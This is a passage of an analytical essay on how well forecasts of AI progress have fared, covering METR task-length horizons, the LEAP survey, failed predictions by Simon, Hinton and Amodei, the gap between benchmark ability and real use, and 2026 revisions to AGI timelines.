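METR's time horizon is an average, not a limit on the length of tasks a model can complete. GPT-5's was 2 hours and 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR hires don't know the project before they start a task, so a two-hour task is one that a new freelancer could finish in two hours. An experienced employee might need much less time.

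On April 20, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute opened a survey asking the LEAP panel and members of the public about the 80% horizon, which was then an hour and a half.

| Group | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year it reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published its figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for the Mythos preview. That figure already exceeded the public's median and nearly matched the other two medians, with more than seven months of the year left.

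METR also warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. Kinniment and colleagues added much longer ones in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks AI could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the 80% horizon would have grown from 3.1 hours to eight in about five months, reaching the experts' mark for 2030 in October 2026.

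A working week is about 40 hours. Cotra's January forecast had a median of 24 hours at 50% success, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. If the November figure also refers to 50% success, as METR's headline figures usually do, the result was near the top of her range. Her median was too low, but her stated uncertainty was reasonable.

Disputes about the exact time horizon make little difference to dates when growth is this fast. METR bases its human task times on successful attempts. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%, which models gain in one to two months at the current pace.

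### Optimistic forecasts that failed

Optimists have also been wrong, sometimes by decades. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 29 years after that deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can, and they still can't.

A list of missing abilities would have improved Simon's forecast about machines doing all human work. Machines in 1965 could barely recognize objects, hold a conversation or pick up a cup, and each of those abilities obviously needed years of research. A list would also have correctly pushed his chess forecast later, but partly for the wrong reason, because researchers would have included choosing moves as humans do, which Deep Blue largely did without.

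In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that medical schools should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. In May 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the reading of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

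A list of subproblems would have worked well for Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists, and he could have got one by asking a radiologist. Besides reading scans, radiologists decide which scan a patient needs, perform biopsies, discuss results with other doctors, and take legal responsibility for a diagnosis. Because the job already existed, a forecaster in 2016 could have observed how much of the working day these tasks fill, whereas nobody can observe how much of AGI depends on hierarchical planning.

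Amodei's March 2025 forecast that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months came true at Anthropic about a year late. He also expected AI to write essentially all code within twelve months, which did not happen even at Anthropic. If he had listed the unsolved subproblems, he might have remembered that AI still had trouble with large codebases and that other companies would need time to change how they work, but he could not have worked out from the list how much time to add. Brooks considered the obstacles to AI programming carefully in 2018 and made a much larger mistake in the other direction.

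Some optimists have checked their own past expectations. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. Progress did speed up, as the horizon's doubling time fell from about 210 days historically and 185 days in 2024 to about 135 days in 2025. But GPT-5's horizon was well under a third of eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months later.

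In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their group's scenario with actual events. In February 2026 they estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by July they had raised this to about 75%. At 65%, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. They were grading their own work, and the result depends on how they combined the measures. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75% in February, though they considered that method worse.

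The recent optimistic errors are mostly months or a few years, much smaller than the 25 years by which researchers misjudged the Putnam. But this comparison is biased in both directions. People remember Hinton's and Amodei's forecasts because they failed, and a recent forecast that something will happen within six months can't be very late yet.

### Ability and use

The forecasts differ in their time horizon, in whether a computer could check the result, and in whether they were about what AI can do or how widely people use a technology.

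| Forecast | Horizon | Subject | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest, test scores | 1 year | Ability, easy to check | Small or moderate, mostly too low |
| LEAP, task length | 8 months | Ability, easy to check | Too slow |
| 2022 tournament, AI tests | Up to 3 years | Ability, easy to check | Too slow |
| 2016 survey, Putnam | 34 years | Ability, easy to check | 25 years too slow |
| 2016 survey, laundry | 6 years | Physical ability | Too fast |
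| AI Digest, revenue | 1 year | Use | Too slow |
| Amodei, 90% of code | 6 months | Use | About a year too fast at Anthropic |
| Hinton, radiologists | 5 years | Ability and use | Too fast |
| 2022 tournament, carbon capture | 2 years | Use | Too fast |

People most clearly underestimated AI on tasks a computer can check. Developers can train models directly on such tasks, so pessimistic forecasts about them have been risky even over a few months. Forecasts of how much AI would be used were not consistently too low. A company can buy an AI subscription in an afternoon, which helps explain why revenue grew so fast, but replacing a radiologist requires a hospital to reorganize its work. Dwarkesh Patel has remarked that models become impressive as quickly as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as quickly as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the AI Digest results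 largely support him, except on revenue.

The gap between test scores and usefulness is still large. Naam considers one extrapolation that puts the best 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's estimate of about 9 minutes. One possible objection is that some of the tasks employees give to AI may be impossible. If more than a fifth were, no system could reach 80% at any length. Even so, the horizons METR measures in tests are a poor guide to how much a company can delegate to AI.

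*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a similar gap with a more direct test. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its general index of ability. A forecaster who listed judgment or on-the-job learning as a missing requirement in 2025 could fairly cite this result, even after badly underestimating the test scores.

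### Forecasts of AGI itself

LEAP's expert median of 2050 is one of the best-documented recent forecasts of AGI, but it assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert thought this 80% likely. On that assumption, the experts gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, so the year by which AGI has an even chance of arriving is closer to 2057 than to 2050. Superforecasters also thought agreement 80% likely, and their median on the same assumption was slightly earlier, at 2047.

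The panel's low forecasts of task length are some reason to expect an earlier date, but not a strong one, because the AI Digest forecasters who were right about test scores disagreed about AGI.

The AI Futures Project has much shorter timelines and revises them often. In 2025 it moved its dates later twice. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved them earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder," an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, went from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, changed their dates only slightly but relied less on METR's task lengths, because nobody knew what length would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite length would. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI was speeding up software engineers.

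The largest revision came on November 10, after METR assessed Anthropic and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the twofold acceleration there. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7. Their previous forecasts were less than three months old, and even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. All of them now think that 2027 will probably bring a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

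If METR is right, this is a case where optimists' forecasts were too slow. But at the low end of METR's range, Anthropic's pace has risen by a factor of only 1.3, and the same 80% share would mean that AI had multiplied the pace by only about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues use that same figure for May in one of their calculations, so the pace would have hardly sped up over the summer, and the revision would lose much of its support.

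They also tried several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods depend on Anthropic's data or on METR's assessment of Anthropic. An error in those sources would move their dates together, just as better language models moved the four test scores together in the 2022 tournament.

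The forecast for 2027 can be checked soon, unlike LEAP's median. It assumes that companies don't deliberately slow down by much. If they slow down more than that, nobody will be able to score the forecast cleanly, because forecasters will have to argue about what would have happened otherwise.
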